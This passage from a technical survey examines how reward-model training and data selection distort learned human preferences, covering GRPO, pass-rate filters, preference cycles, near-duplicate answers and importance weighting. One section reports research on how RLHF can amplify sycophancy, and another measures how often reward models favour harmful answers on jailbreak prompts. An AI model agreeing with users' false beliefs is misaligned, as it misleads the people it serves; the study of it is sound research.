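Suppose a share p of the labels on a kind of pair favour answer A, and let q be the chance that the judge's verdict is A. The judge agrees with a label for A with probability q and with a label for B with probability 1 − q, so training climbs

p h(q) + (1 − p) h(1 − q).

With h = ln, this is the log loss with its sign reversed, and the maximum is at q = p. With h(t) = t, the slope in q is 2p − 1 everywhere, so q rises to 1 whenever A has a majority. For GRPO, 2 arcsin √q and 2 arcsin √(1 − q) add up to π, so the objective is (2p − 1) × 2 arcsin √q plus a constant, which is also highest at q = 1 when A has a majority. **Under plain REINFORCE or GRPO, a 51% majority and a 99% majority lead to the same verdict with certainty.** The symmetric losses in the previous section do not capture the size of the majority for the same reason.

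Rejection sampling represents disagreement only if the groups are large enough. With M samples per pair and no step when all of them are wrong, the slope of h is

(1 − (1 − t)^M) / t,

which is M at t = 0 instead of infinity. When q is close to 1, labels for A push it up with slope 1 and labels for B push it down with slope M. If the odds in favour of A are M to 1 or more, the labels for B can't hold q below 1. A judge trained with 4 samples per pair learns an 80% preference as certain. With 8 samples it learns 84%, and with 16 about 80.5%. Davis and Recht describe a version that keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of correct judgements, which gives exactly ln t but takes many samples when t is small.

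*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same truncated logarithm and recommends it over GRPO. In its experiments, GRPO drove the pass rates of individual prompts towards 0 or 1, while the truncated logarithm kept them spread out. The tasks had checkable answers, so the experiments did not test whether the method reproduces a split among annotators.

Fine-tuning on a fixed set of correct judgements has a different effect. Suppose p and q are both 0.8. If the developer keeps every correct judgement, 94% of those kept favour A, because labels for A are more common and the judge agrees with them more often. Xu and colleagues, who alternate reinforcement learning with rejection sampling, sample four judgements per pair and keep one correct one, which would give 87%. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) requires the judge to be correct in both orders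 of the answers. Its labels are synthetic, but on human labels with the same split, this rule would give about 98% if the two judgements were independent.

The usual KL penalty makes little difference. Under plain REINFORCE with penalty coefficient β, the best judge multiplies its initial odds on A by e^((2p − 1)/β). Hu and colleagues use β = 0.001 with GRPO. Under plain REINFORCE, that value would multiply the odds by e^600 for an 80% majority (p = 0.8).

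When a judge that writes scores is rewarded only for putting the answers in the right order, scores of 9 and 8 receive the same reward as scores of 9 and 2, so the labels do not determine the size of the gap. Whitehouse and colleagues found that a judge that saw both answers together gave larger score differences than one that scored each answer separately, although both trained on the same pairs. A developer who uses these differences in policy training is relying on a quantity that did not affect the judge's reward.

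### Evidence on lost disagreement

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, changed the reward so that a model could express uncertainty. Their models output the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The expected reward is then highest when a model outputs the true probability, even under plain REINFORCE.

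GRPO still produced extreme predictions. On simulated data, the average distance between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.239 with GRPO and 0.002 without the division by the standard deviation. For a 4-billion-parameter language model predicting the results of gene experiments, it was 0.292 and 0.036. Bereket and Leskovec trace the error to the way rewards vary within a group. When a model predicts that yes is more likely, a no outcome spreads the rewards widely, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. Accuracy was almost the same with and without the division. They mention preference modelling as a possible use but did not test it. Their results suggest training a judge by asking for a probability, rewarding its logarithm and leaving out the division.

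In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. On items with strong disagreement, including preferences between chatbot answers, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 18% of 50 comparisons. These were general models, not trained judges, and their training differed in other ways, so the evidence about judges is indirect. They also found that asking a model for the percentage of annotators who would choose a label nearly always worked better on these items than sampling ten verdicts and counting them. The share of a judge's sampled verdicts that favor one answer is therefore a doubtful estimate of how annotators would divide.

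### Dropping groups with equal rewards

When all judgements in a group earn the same reward, GRPO gives each a weight of zero because it subtracts the group's mean. Discarding the group therefore does not change the reward gradient. If the developer replaces it with another pair, the average step grows by the same factor for all pairs and keeps its direction. The filter Xu and colleagues apply during training works this way, so it does not change h.

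The KL penalty still has a nonzero gradient when every sample in a group gets the same reward, so dropping the group also removes the penalty's restraint on pairs that the judge already decides the same way every time. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also has a nonzero term for groups in which every sample is wrong, and dropping those groups removes one term from its approximation to the logarithm.

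Removing pairs once, before training, is different because a pair that produces equal rewards at that point might produce mixed ones later. It can also change the share of labels that favour A. The table assumes that 80% of labels favour A, the judge chooses A 80% of the time, and the developer samples eight judgements per pair.

| Rule | Labels for A kept | Labels for B kept | Share for A afterwards |
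|---|---|---|---|
| Drop pairs judged all right or all wrong | 83% | 83% | 80% |
| Drop pairs judged all right | 83% | 100% | 77% |
| Drop pairs judged all wrong | 100% | 83% | 83% |
| Drop all right, keep half of those with 5 to 7 right | 44% | 99% | 64% |
| Keep pairs judged right at most 60% of the time | 6% | 99% | 19% |

*LORE* (2025), which trains a model to judge search results, uses a rule like the fourth one but doesn't specify that it keeps half. Hu and colleagues start with the last rule. On its own, it would reverse the majority, and a judge trained with GRPO on the remaining labels would learn to choose B with certainty. Their check with a larger model reduces this risk, since a larger model that also prefers A would reject most of the labels for B. But then hardly any labels for A or B survive, and the judge learns almost nothing from such pairs.

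### Keeping a band of pass rates

Some developers drop more than the groups with equal rewards and keep only prompts whose pass rate (the share of samples that are correct) lies within a band. If the pass rates were known exactly, this filter would make h flat outside the band, much as a cap flattens a loss.

If the filter keeps only prompts with pass rates between 30% and 70%, consider a judge that initially picks A with probability q = 0.5. When most labels favor A, GRPO raises q to 0.7. Beyond that, labels for A have a pass rate above 70% and labels for B have one below 30%, so the filter excludes both and q stops rising. This limit is the same whether 55% or 99% of labels favor A.

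One-sided bands do more damage. With only an upper limit of 60%, labels for A drop out when q passes 0.6, while labels for B remain and push it back down, so q stays near 0.6 however large the majority for A is. With only a lower limit of 40%, a judge that starts at q = 0.3 trains only on labels for B and becomes certain of B, even if 80% of annotators chose A.

Pass rates are estimated from a few samples, so the filter's cutoffs are inexact. With 16 samples and a true pass rate of 90%, about 1.7% of groups still have a measured pass rate between 30% and 70%. Under GRPO, the judge therefore keeps moving towards certainty very slowly instead of stopping.

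Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, tested such bands on models that solve maths problems, not on judges. They proved that, under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the distance between the initial model and the best model is at least t(1 − t)/(2β²), where t is the pass rate. This bound is largest when the pass rate is one half. They then trained language models with GRPO on 16 problems per step and 16 solutions per problem, replacing filtered-out problems to keep every batch full. They report scores averaged over five maths benchmarks.

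| Pass rates kept | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3 | 39.6 |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 | 39.9 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 | – |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 | – |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 | 41.8 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 | – |
| Below 0.6 | 25.8 | – |
| Above 0.4 | 23.8 | – |

Training with the narrowest band beat the best validation result of unfiltered training in less than half as many updates, but it filtered out so many problems that training took longer overall.

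Some of these differences may be noise. Dropping only the all-wrong groups gave the smaller model 24.9, and dropping only the all-right groups gave 24.2, although both rules remove groups with no gradient from the correctness reward. The experiment also rewarded format and language, which can vary within such groups. Even so, a spread of three points between nearly equivalent filters is large compared with the best band's gain of 3.8. But scores rose steadily as the band narrowed to 0.3–0.7, and the larger model also improved, which makes a real benefit more likely.

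A model that solves a maths problem half the time can learn to solve it every time, but a judge cannot learn to match every label on pairs that divide annotators evenly. The filter drops pairs with a clear majority as the judge learns them, so evenly split pairs take up a growing share of each batch, as they do in uncertainty sampling.

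## How the mix of comparisons changes the preferences learned

If the selection of pairs doesn't depend on their labels, a reward model still learns the correct score gap for any pair it can fit separately from the others. With three or more answers to the same prompt, even an unlimited network can't fit every pair separately. It gives each answer one score, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If the true preferences don't add up this way, the model is misspecified, and its scores depend on which pairs it trains on, even if annotators label every pair honestly and no label is dropped or reweighted.

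### What the fitted scores match

Suppose a developer draws both answers in each pair independently from a distribution π over answers to one prompt. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. When the score r(y) rises, the average log loss changes at a rate proportional to

π(y) Σ π(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)].

At the best fit this slope is zero for every answer, so

**Σ π(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ π(z) P(y, z).**

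The right-hand side is y's average win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against answers drawn from π, and the left-hand side is the model's prediction of that rate. Munos, Valko and colleagues prove this equality in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). They also show that if the fitted model mispredicts even one pair, some other distribution over the same answers leads to different reward gaps. Their proof makes one answer in the mispredicted pair more common. The other answer's true and predicted win rates then change by different amounts, so the old scores no longer satisfy the equation.

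The identity also implies that answers with higher average win rates get higher scores, because its left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer. Voting theorists call the average win rate the Borda count, and Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to the mathematician Zermelo.

If the selection rule chooses pairs instead of drawing answers independently, the identity changes slightly. The model then matches each answer's win rate in the comparisons that included it. Different answers may have been compared with different opponents, so a higher win rate no longer guarantees a higher score.

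### A cycle of three answers

The simplest preferences that no set of scores can reproduce form a cycle, as when 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. If all three pairs are equally common, every answer wins half of its comparisons, so all the scores are equal.

If the developer leaves out the A–C pair, the model can fit the two remaining pairs exactly. A scores ln 1.5 (about 0.41) above B, and B scores the same amount above C. The model therefore ranks A first and predicts that 69% of annotators prefer A to C, when 60% prefer C. In policy training with β = 0.1, the gap of 0.81 between A and C multiplies the odds of A over C by about 3,300. Leaving out the B–C pair instead ranks C first, then A, then B, again with gaps of 0.41, and leaving out A–B ranks B first.

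This can happen even when no pair is missing. The table shows the effect of changing how common the A–C pair is while the other two pairs stay equally common.

| Frequency of A–C relative to each other pair | Score of A minus score of C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | A |
| 1 | 0 | Tie |
| 2 | −0.16 | C |

The second row also applies when the two answers in each pair are drawn independently from a model that produces B twice as often as A or C. A's score rises because A usually beats B. More generally, an answer's score rises when the answers it beats become more common, which matters when the policy generates the pairs for the next round of training.

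### How consistent annotators produce inconsistent totals

A cycle can appear even if every annotator is rational. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people. In the notation used here, one ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If 60% of annotators are divided evenly among these rankings and the other 40% choose at random, the result is exactly the 60% cycle.

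Pooling can also cause misspecification when nobody disagrees about the order. Suppose half the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with a gap of 4 between A and B and another 4 between B and C, while the other half are indifferent and choose at random. Together, they choose A over B 74% of the time, B over C 74% of the time and A over C 75% of the time. The first two figures correspond to gaps of 1.05 each, so a Bradley-Terry model with those gaps would predict 89% for A over C. The pooled figure can't exceed 75%, because the indifferent annotators choose A only half the time.

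The fitted gap between A and C is 1.48 when all three pairs are equally common and 2.10 when the A–C pair is left out. The ranking is the same in both cases, but at β = 0.1 the larger gap makes the odds multiplier for A over C about 500 times larger. A developer who compares only answers of similar quality would get the larger gap.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator was told to apply, or a passing error of judgement. They prove that when all pairs are equally common, Bradley-Terry training with a small penalty on large scores combines hidden contexts by Borda count.

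Their leading example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Including it benefits users by 1.2 units on average, but 80% of the labels favour answers without it, so the reward model scores answers with it 1.39 lower. More labels from the same users would not help, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much.

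Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. But if the hidden context adds noise with the same distribution to every answer, independently across answers, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility under mild conditions. The Pell Grant example falls outside this case because income affects the value of one answer much more than the other.

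They also measured the effect of pooling on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged about half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training).

| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
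|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mix of criteria clearly matters here, although the test covers only three mixes. It also doesn't isolate the cycle-like inconsistency, since a model trained on one criterion may not have learned the other.

Siththaranjan and colleagues detect hidden context by training a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, the answer explained 89% of the variation in utility on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. In another version, ranking answers by the low end of the range instead of the average reduced the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without lowering accuracy on helpfulness.

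### What a disagreement-seeking rule over-represents

If a share m of the population disagrees with everyone else on a topic, and the model predicts the split correctly, uncertainty sampling in proportion to q(1 − q) gives the topic a weight of m(1 − m). This weight is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.05 for a 5% minority. An evenly split topic therefore gets about five times as many labels as one on which 5% dissent, however much that minority cares. A pair on which everyone is indifferent gets as many labels as one that splits the population into hostile halves, because the model predicts a 50% preference in both cases.

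These extra labels can change which answer wins. Suppose a prompt has three answers: a bold one, a plain one and a poor one. From best to worst, 60% of annotators rank them bold, plain, poor. Another 35% rank them plain, poor, bold, and the last 5% rank them poor, plain, bold. The bold answer then beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the plain answer beats the poor one 95% of the time.

| Query rule | Plain minus bold | Plain minus poor |
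|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally | 0.22 | 1.35 |
| In proportion to q(1 − q) | 0.08 | 1.26 |
| Only predicted gaps below 0.7, starting from equal scores | −0.41 | 0.70 |

With equal sampling, the plain answer ranks first because almost everyone prefers it to the poor one. According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda count ranks broadly acceptable answers above polarising ones. Uncertainty sampling weakens this effect because the plain answer's advantage comes from a comparison that the model soon learns to predict easily.

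The last rule reverses the order. It stops querying the plain–poor pair when the gap between their scores reaches 0.7. The bold answer's score continues to rise until its lead over the poor answer also passes 0.7, and the rule stops querying that pair too. This removes comparisons in which 40% of annotators would have preferred even a poor answer to the bold one. After that, only the bold–plain pair affects the bold answer's score, and the bold answer wins that comparison.

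This population is invented, and 0.7 is a narrow band. The size of the effect in real data depends on how often answers divide annotators this way. The effect can occur even when no group is under-represented among the annotators, so recruiting a balanced panel would not prevent it.

### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and each version adds more comparisons. In the 60% cycle, adding a paraphrase of B has the same effect as doubling B's frequency. A now has two opponents that it usually beats, so it moves to first place, with a score 0.20 above C's, even though the paraphrase adds no information about what people prefer.

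In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a training method robust to approximate clones if, when an answer very close to an existing one is added, the two get nearly the same score and the other scores change very little. They prove that standard Bradley-Terry training with a penalty on large scores is not robust in this sense.

Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. It then multiplies each pair's loss by the weights of both its answers. A near-duplicate shares the original's region, so the two together have about the weight the original had alone. In the cycle, B and its paraphrase would together count about as much as A or C, and the three-way tie would return. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust if annotators' rewards change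 smoothly between similar answers.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the effect of near-duplicates on one prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates to the data changed the topic with the highest average reward under standard training from romance to art, but barely changed the averages under the weighted method. Each description had only one comparison, as in real preference data, so the effect can occur without the many comparisons per pair that the theorems assume. However, the researchers built the example to show the problem, and they say it doesn't indicate how common such duplicates are in practice.

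Using the weights also requires choosing an embedding, a distance measure and a reference space, and Halpern and colleagues point out that robustness holds only relative to these choices. The weighted loss approximates training on answers spread evenly over the reference space. This even spread may be far from the target distribution, since large regions of an embedding space can consist of answers that no user would ever see. The weights make the reward model insensitive to paraphrases, but whether they bring it closer to the intended objective is a separate question, discussed with importance weighting in the next section.

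### How much average utility the policy can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, judge a training method by how useful its final policy is to users. In their model, each user gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses answer x over answer y with probability σ(η × difference in utility), where η measures how sharply people distinguish better answers from worse ones. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces, so 1 is the best possible value.

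They compare reinforcement learning from human feedback with Nash learning, which Munos and colleagues propose. Nash learning fits a model that takes two answers and predicts which one people prefer. It then looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival policy. The table gives the worst-case distortion for large η. Direct preference optimization has the same bounds as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

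| Setting | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy free to move | At least about η, at most of order η² | About η/2 |
| KL limit on the policy, answers drawn independently | Grows at least exponentially with η | About η/2 |
| KL limit on the policy, pairs drawn jointly | No bound | About η/2 |

If each user gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2, so Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee. Gölz and colleagues suggest setting η to 4.6, at which someone picks the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. The upper bound on distortion is then 2.34 for Nash learning and about 5.5 for reinforcement learning from human feedback with an unconstrained policy.

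The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the answers annotators compare and the answers the policy can produce. Here is a version of the construction with η = 5.

| Answer | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

Annotators choose *a* over *b* 71% of the time. Both usually lose to *c*, but *b* wins 3.6% of the time and *a* wins 3.2%, because the small minority strongly prefers *b*. If the three answers are equally common in the comparisons, the reward model scores *a* above *b*. If *c* is 150 times as common as each of the others, nearly all the evidence about *a* and *b* comes from comparisons with *c*, so the model scores *b* above *a*.

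This does harm only if the policy can't produce c. Suppose the starting model almost never produces c, and the KL limit lets training only shift probability between a and b. The policy that maximises the expected score then puts nearly all of its probability on b, which has less than a sixth of a's average utility.

The effect is milder with a fixed penalty than with a limit. The score gap in favour of b is only about 0.03, which at β = 0.1 raises the odds of b over a by about a third. The larger loss is the gap of 0.89 in a's favour that direct comparisons between a and b alone would have given, enough to multiply the odds of a over b by about 7,500.

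The last row of the table is the most relevant to selection rules, because choosing pairs by predicted gap, ensemble disagreement or similarity means drawing the two answers jointly. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes and samples new and highly ranked language models more often.

These bounds all describe the worst case over possible populations, so they don't predict the loss for an actual population. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the compared answers come from the same distribution as the starting model's output. This is common when developers first collect preferences, and becomes less common as they add selection rules and answers from other models.

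### A reversed sign in the study of sycophancy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give an example where misspecification changes the direction of a bias. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. They show that light policy training makes agreement more common if, averaged over the starting model's output, answers that agree have a higher reward than answers that correct the user.

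If the Bradley-Terry model is correctly specified, this reward gap equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. So if annotators favour agreement by this measure, the reward does too. The counterexample has four answers. Answers a and b agree with the user and make up 10% and 50% of the starting model's output. Answers c and d correct the user and make up 30% and 10%.

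| Share of annotators who prefer the agreeing answer | Against c | Against d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| b | 35.6% | 98.0% |

Of the annotators, 49.1% prefer a to b and 5.6% prefer c to d. Most prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b, which forms a cycle. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316, but the fitted reward favours correction by 0.066.

The win-rate identity explains the reversal. Summing the identity over the two agreeing answers cancels the comparisons between them, so the fitted model must match the overall rate at which agreeing answers beat correcting ones. That rate is 48.4%, slightly below half. The 98% preference for b over d corresponds to log-odds of 3.9, but each comparison adds at most one win to the total.

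The result also depends on the mix of comparisons. Suppose the developer generates c and d 20% of the time each for the training comparisons, and everything else stays the same, including the annotators and their preferences. Solving the same equations gives an average reward gap of about 0.31 in favour of agreement, still measured over the starting model's original output. Light policy training would now increase sycophancy instead of reducing it.

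Shapira and colleagues also prove that if the preference for agreement is strong enough, the learned reward favours agreement even when the reward model is misspecified. Suppose the true and predicted probabilities of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one all lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are wrong by 5 percentage points on average. The learned reward is then guaranteed to favour agreement if the average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are above 0.56. A 64% preference for agreement in every comparison would be enough.

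In their experiments, a language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of prompts containing a mistaken belief, and public reward models scored the answers. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers from another model and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that such reward gaps exist and affect behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the gaps came from annotators' preferences or from the mix of comparisons. The two kinds of answer were also written under different instructions, which may have produced differences in style that affected the scores.

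### When the mix does not matter

A rich enough model of a consistent preference has none of these problems. If 69% of annotators in the three-answer example preferred A to C, instead of 40%, the gaps would be 0.41, 0.41 and 0.81 in every row of the table, even after leaving out any one pair. The developer would then need only enough labels and a set of comparisons that connects all the answers.

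This kind of consistency is hard to satisfy, though, because the log-odds must add up across every set of three answers. The example in which half the annotators have strong preferences and half are indifferent fails this test, even though no annotator holds an opposing view. A weaker condition guarantees the ranking but not the gaps between scores. If one answer does better than another against every possible opponent, it has the higher average win rate, and therefore the higher score, under any distribution of independently drawn answers.

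The network must also be able to express the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that, for some populations, a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two answers the wrong way round even when every annotator agrees on which is better. This can happen because all the comparisons share the same weights, and the fit can favour the directions in feature space that most of the comparisons involve. Later work extended the result to richer model classes.

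Munos and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a model that takes both answers as input. Such a model can predict 60% for all three pairs in the cycle, and the Nash policy then produces each answer a third of the time. The model's best prediction for each pair doesn't depend on how often the other pairs appear, but only in the ideal case. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a finite network trained on limited data will still be more accurate on the pairs it has seen more often. A pairwise model also can't recover how strongly people prefer an answer. It would predict that 80% of the students prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, and a policy trained on it would still leave the information out.

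## Reweighting selected data, and when it helps

Importance weights are the obvious remedy if the fitted scores depend on which comparisons the model trains on. The weights of 1.8 and 0.2 in the opening example restored the intended fit because the developer knew both the target mix and the training mix. In active learning, the selection probabilities change with every new label, so the developer has to calculate the weights as the data come in.

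### Weights for a stream of pairs

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) gives a method for examples that arrive one at a time. For each example, the learner calculates a probability p from the example and the labels collected so far. It gets the label with probability p and weights each labelled example by 1/p. An example with loss ℓ adds ℓ/p to the total with probability p and nothing otherwise, which is ℓ on average. This average holds for any model and any rule for setting p, as long as p is above zero.

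Reweighting can make individual updates vary widely even when their average is correct. In the earlier example, a reward model scored the worse answer 5 points above the better one, and uncertainty sampling selected that pair about once in 150 appearances. The weight of 150 restores the pair's average influence, but all of it comes from one very large update. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the weighted loss converges on the true loss if p, the probability of selection, never falls below some floor. In the worst case, this takes 2/floor² times as many labels as random labelling, or 200 times as many with a floor of 0.1.

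Their own rule needs no floor. It keeps every candidate model that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one, and sets p to the largest difference in loss between any two of them on the new example. Examples on which the candidates' losses differ a lot therefore get small weights. The number of labels needed still includes a term proportional to the best achievable loss times the length of the stream, and no active learning method can avoid that term. Human preferences are noisy, so even the best reward model has a substantial loss, and active learning can't achieve the large savings in labels that are possible on clean data.

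Large weights can also do harm. Van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, built a dataset with two dense clusters surrounded by a ring of outliers. A classifier trained on the weighted selection did worse than one trained on a random sample, often because one heavily weighted outlier distorted the fit. They found this failure hard to trigger on purpose, so it may be rare. Their other objection, which applies more widely, is that even when weights correct how much a neglected region counts, the learner still has only a few examples from it.

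### Drawing from a fixed pool

Annotation projects usually draw pairs without replacement from an unlabelled pool. The natural weight for a pair drawn with probability q from a pool of N is 1/(Nq), but this gives the wrong average because a pair that has been drawn is missing from every later draw. If a developer buys ten labels and the rule almost always draws a certain pair first, that pair contributes its proper share to the first draw and nothing to the other nine, so it has a tenth of its proper influence. A pair that the rule rarely draws keeps nearly all of its influence, so the weights overcorrect for the selection rule.

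Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, solve this in two steps. Their plain estimator, PURE, adds the losses of the pairs already drawn back into each later term, which makes every term correct on average. But it gives early draws more weight than late ones for no good reason. With ten uniform draws from a pool of 100, where nothing needs correcting, the weights fall from 1.09 to 0.91. The levelled estimator, LURE, removes this imbalance. It gives the m-th draw the weight

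v = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] × [1 / ((N − m + 1) q) − 1],

where M is the total number of draws and q is the probability that the rule gave to the drawn pair among those still in the pool.

With a pool of 100 pairs and a budget of 10, a uniform rule would give every pair a probability of 0.01 on the first draw.

- If q = 0.05, then 1/(100 × 0.05) − 1 = −0.8, and v = 1 − 0.8 × 90/99 ≈ **0.27**.
- If q = 0.002, then 1/(100 × 0.002) − 1 = 4, and v = 1 + 4 × 90/99 ≈ **4.6**.

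The rule made one pair five times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, and the other one-fifth as likely, so simple inverse weights would be 0.2 and 5. The LURE weights are slightly closer to 1, and they reach 1 when the developer labels the whole pool. Under uniform sampling they are always 1.

Weighting doesn't necessarily make the estimate noisier. If the rule could draw pairs in proportion to their losses, LURE would give the pool's average loss exactly after any number of draws, because lower weights would offset higher losses. The losses aren't known until the pairs are labeled, but a rule that roughly predicts them gets part of this benefit.

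### Pairs with no chance of selection

Both estimators require every pair still in the pool to have some chance of selection at every draw. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring pair violates this condition at every draw. If a rule never selects certain pairs, the estimate is too low by the sum of their losses divided by N. For example, if a threshold rule never queries 40 of the 100 pairs and their average loss is 0.3, the estimate is 0.12 too low, and training on it leaves those 40 pairs out of the objective.

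Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to randomise such a rule. The developer can use a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities, each proportional to an exponential of the pair's score. Alternatively, the developer can draw a pair uniformly with probability ε and otherwise take the top-scoring pair, as before.

The second repair is correct on average but can waste most of the labels. With ε = 0.1 and the same pool and budget, about one of the ten draws is uniformly random. That pair has a weight between 9 and 10, while the deliberately chosen pairs have weights of 0.1 or less, so the random pair carries about 95% of the total weight. Raising ε to 0.5 gives about five random pairs, but they still carry nearly all the weight. With full correction, the model therefore learns almost entirely from the random draws. A softmax that makes favoured pairs a few times more likely than others,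 instead of hundreds of times, gives the deliberately chosen pairs some influence.

### Better estimates but worse networks

Farquhar and colleagues first used the weights to estimate the loss of fixed models, and both estimators removed the bias. They then trained models on the weighted data. They deliberately chose a misspecified model, a linear regression on curved data, and it improved clearly, coming close to the best possible test loss with few labels.

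The other model was a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty about its roughly 80,000 parameters. It classified handwritten digits from an unbalanced dataset with noisy labels. Reweighting slightly increased the test loss and reduced accuracy a little more noticeably, even though the weighted estimates were less biased and no noisier. In three variations of the experiment, reweighting either did slight harm or made no difference.

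They attribute this to a second bias, which comes from overfitting. Active learning picks hard examples, so the unweighted loss on them overstates the loss on the whole pool. Overfitting has the opposite effect, because a network fits its training examples better than new ones. In the digit experiment the two biases were about the same size and partly cancelled, so removing the selection bias by reweighting left the overfitting bias with nothing to offset it.

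Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this explanation on networks that overfit less because their prior favors fewer layers. If cancellation were the full explanation, LURE should have helped these networks. It brought no improvement across nine regression datasets, with 40 runs each. Murray and colleagues propose instead that LURE's weights reduce bias but add variance, which offsets the benefit. They also argue that the error from variance always adds to the error from bias, so the two cannot cancel.

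The variance explanation fits both sets of results, while the cancellation explanation fits only the first, but neither experiment is conclusive. If variance is the reason, weights that did not help with a small actively selected dataset could still help a reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs, because variance falls as the number of labels grows.

The effective number of labels, (Σw)² / Σw², is a common approximation of how much reweighting increases variance. In the opening example, half the pairs have a weight of 1.8 and half have 0.2, so 1,000 labels give about as much precision as 610 equally weighted ones. That loss is reasonable if the model is misspecified. A model that could fit everyday and technical questions separately would lose the same precision without any benefit, since selection that ignores the labels doesn't change its best fit. David MacKay dismissed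 the bias from active learning in 1992 on similar grounds, and Farquhar and colleagues reply that this assumes a well-specified model.

### Weights in large networks

Reweighting may also have little lasting effect on a network large enough to memorise its training labels. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights clearly changed the predictions early in training, but after enough passes over the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Flipping 5% of the labels did not change this, because the networks could memorise the wrong labels too.

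This happens because a network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering the log loss by making its predictions more extreme. For simple linear models, the class boundary then depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a theoretical account of why the effect of the weights fades in deep networks.

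In a reward model, the size of the gap between two answers' rewards matters as well as their order. Suppose a pair has a single label and weight w, and the network can set its gap freely. Once the gap is large, training widens it at a rate of about we^(−gap), so after training time t the gap is about ln t + ln w. A weight of 10 therefore adds about 2.3 to the gap however long training lasts. That addition never changes which answer scores higher, and it becomes a small part of the gap as the gap grows. But in policy training with β = 0.1, it would multiply the odds between the answers by about ten billion. Importance weights can therefore still distort the gaps in a memorising network after they have stopped correcting the order of answers.

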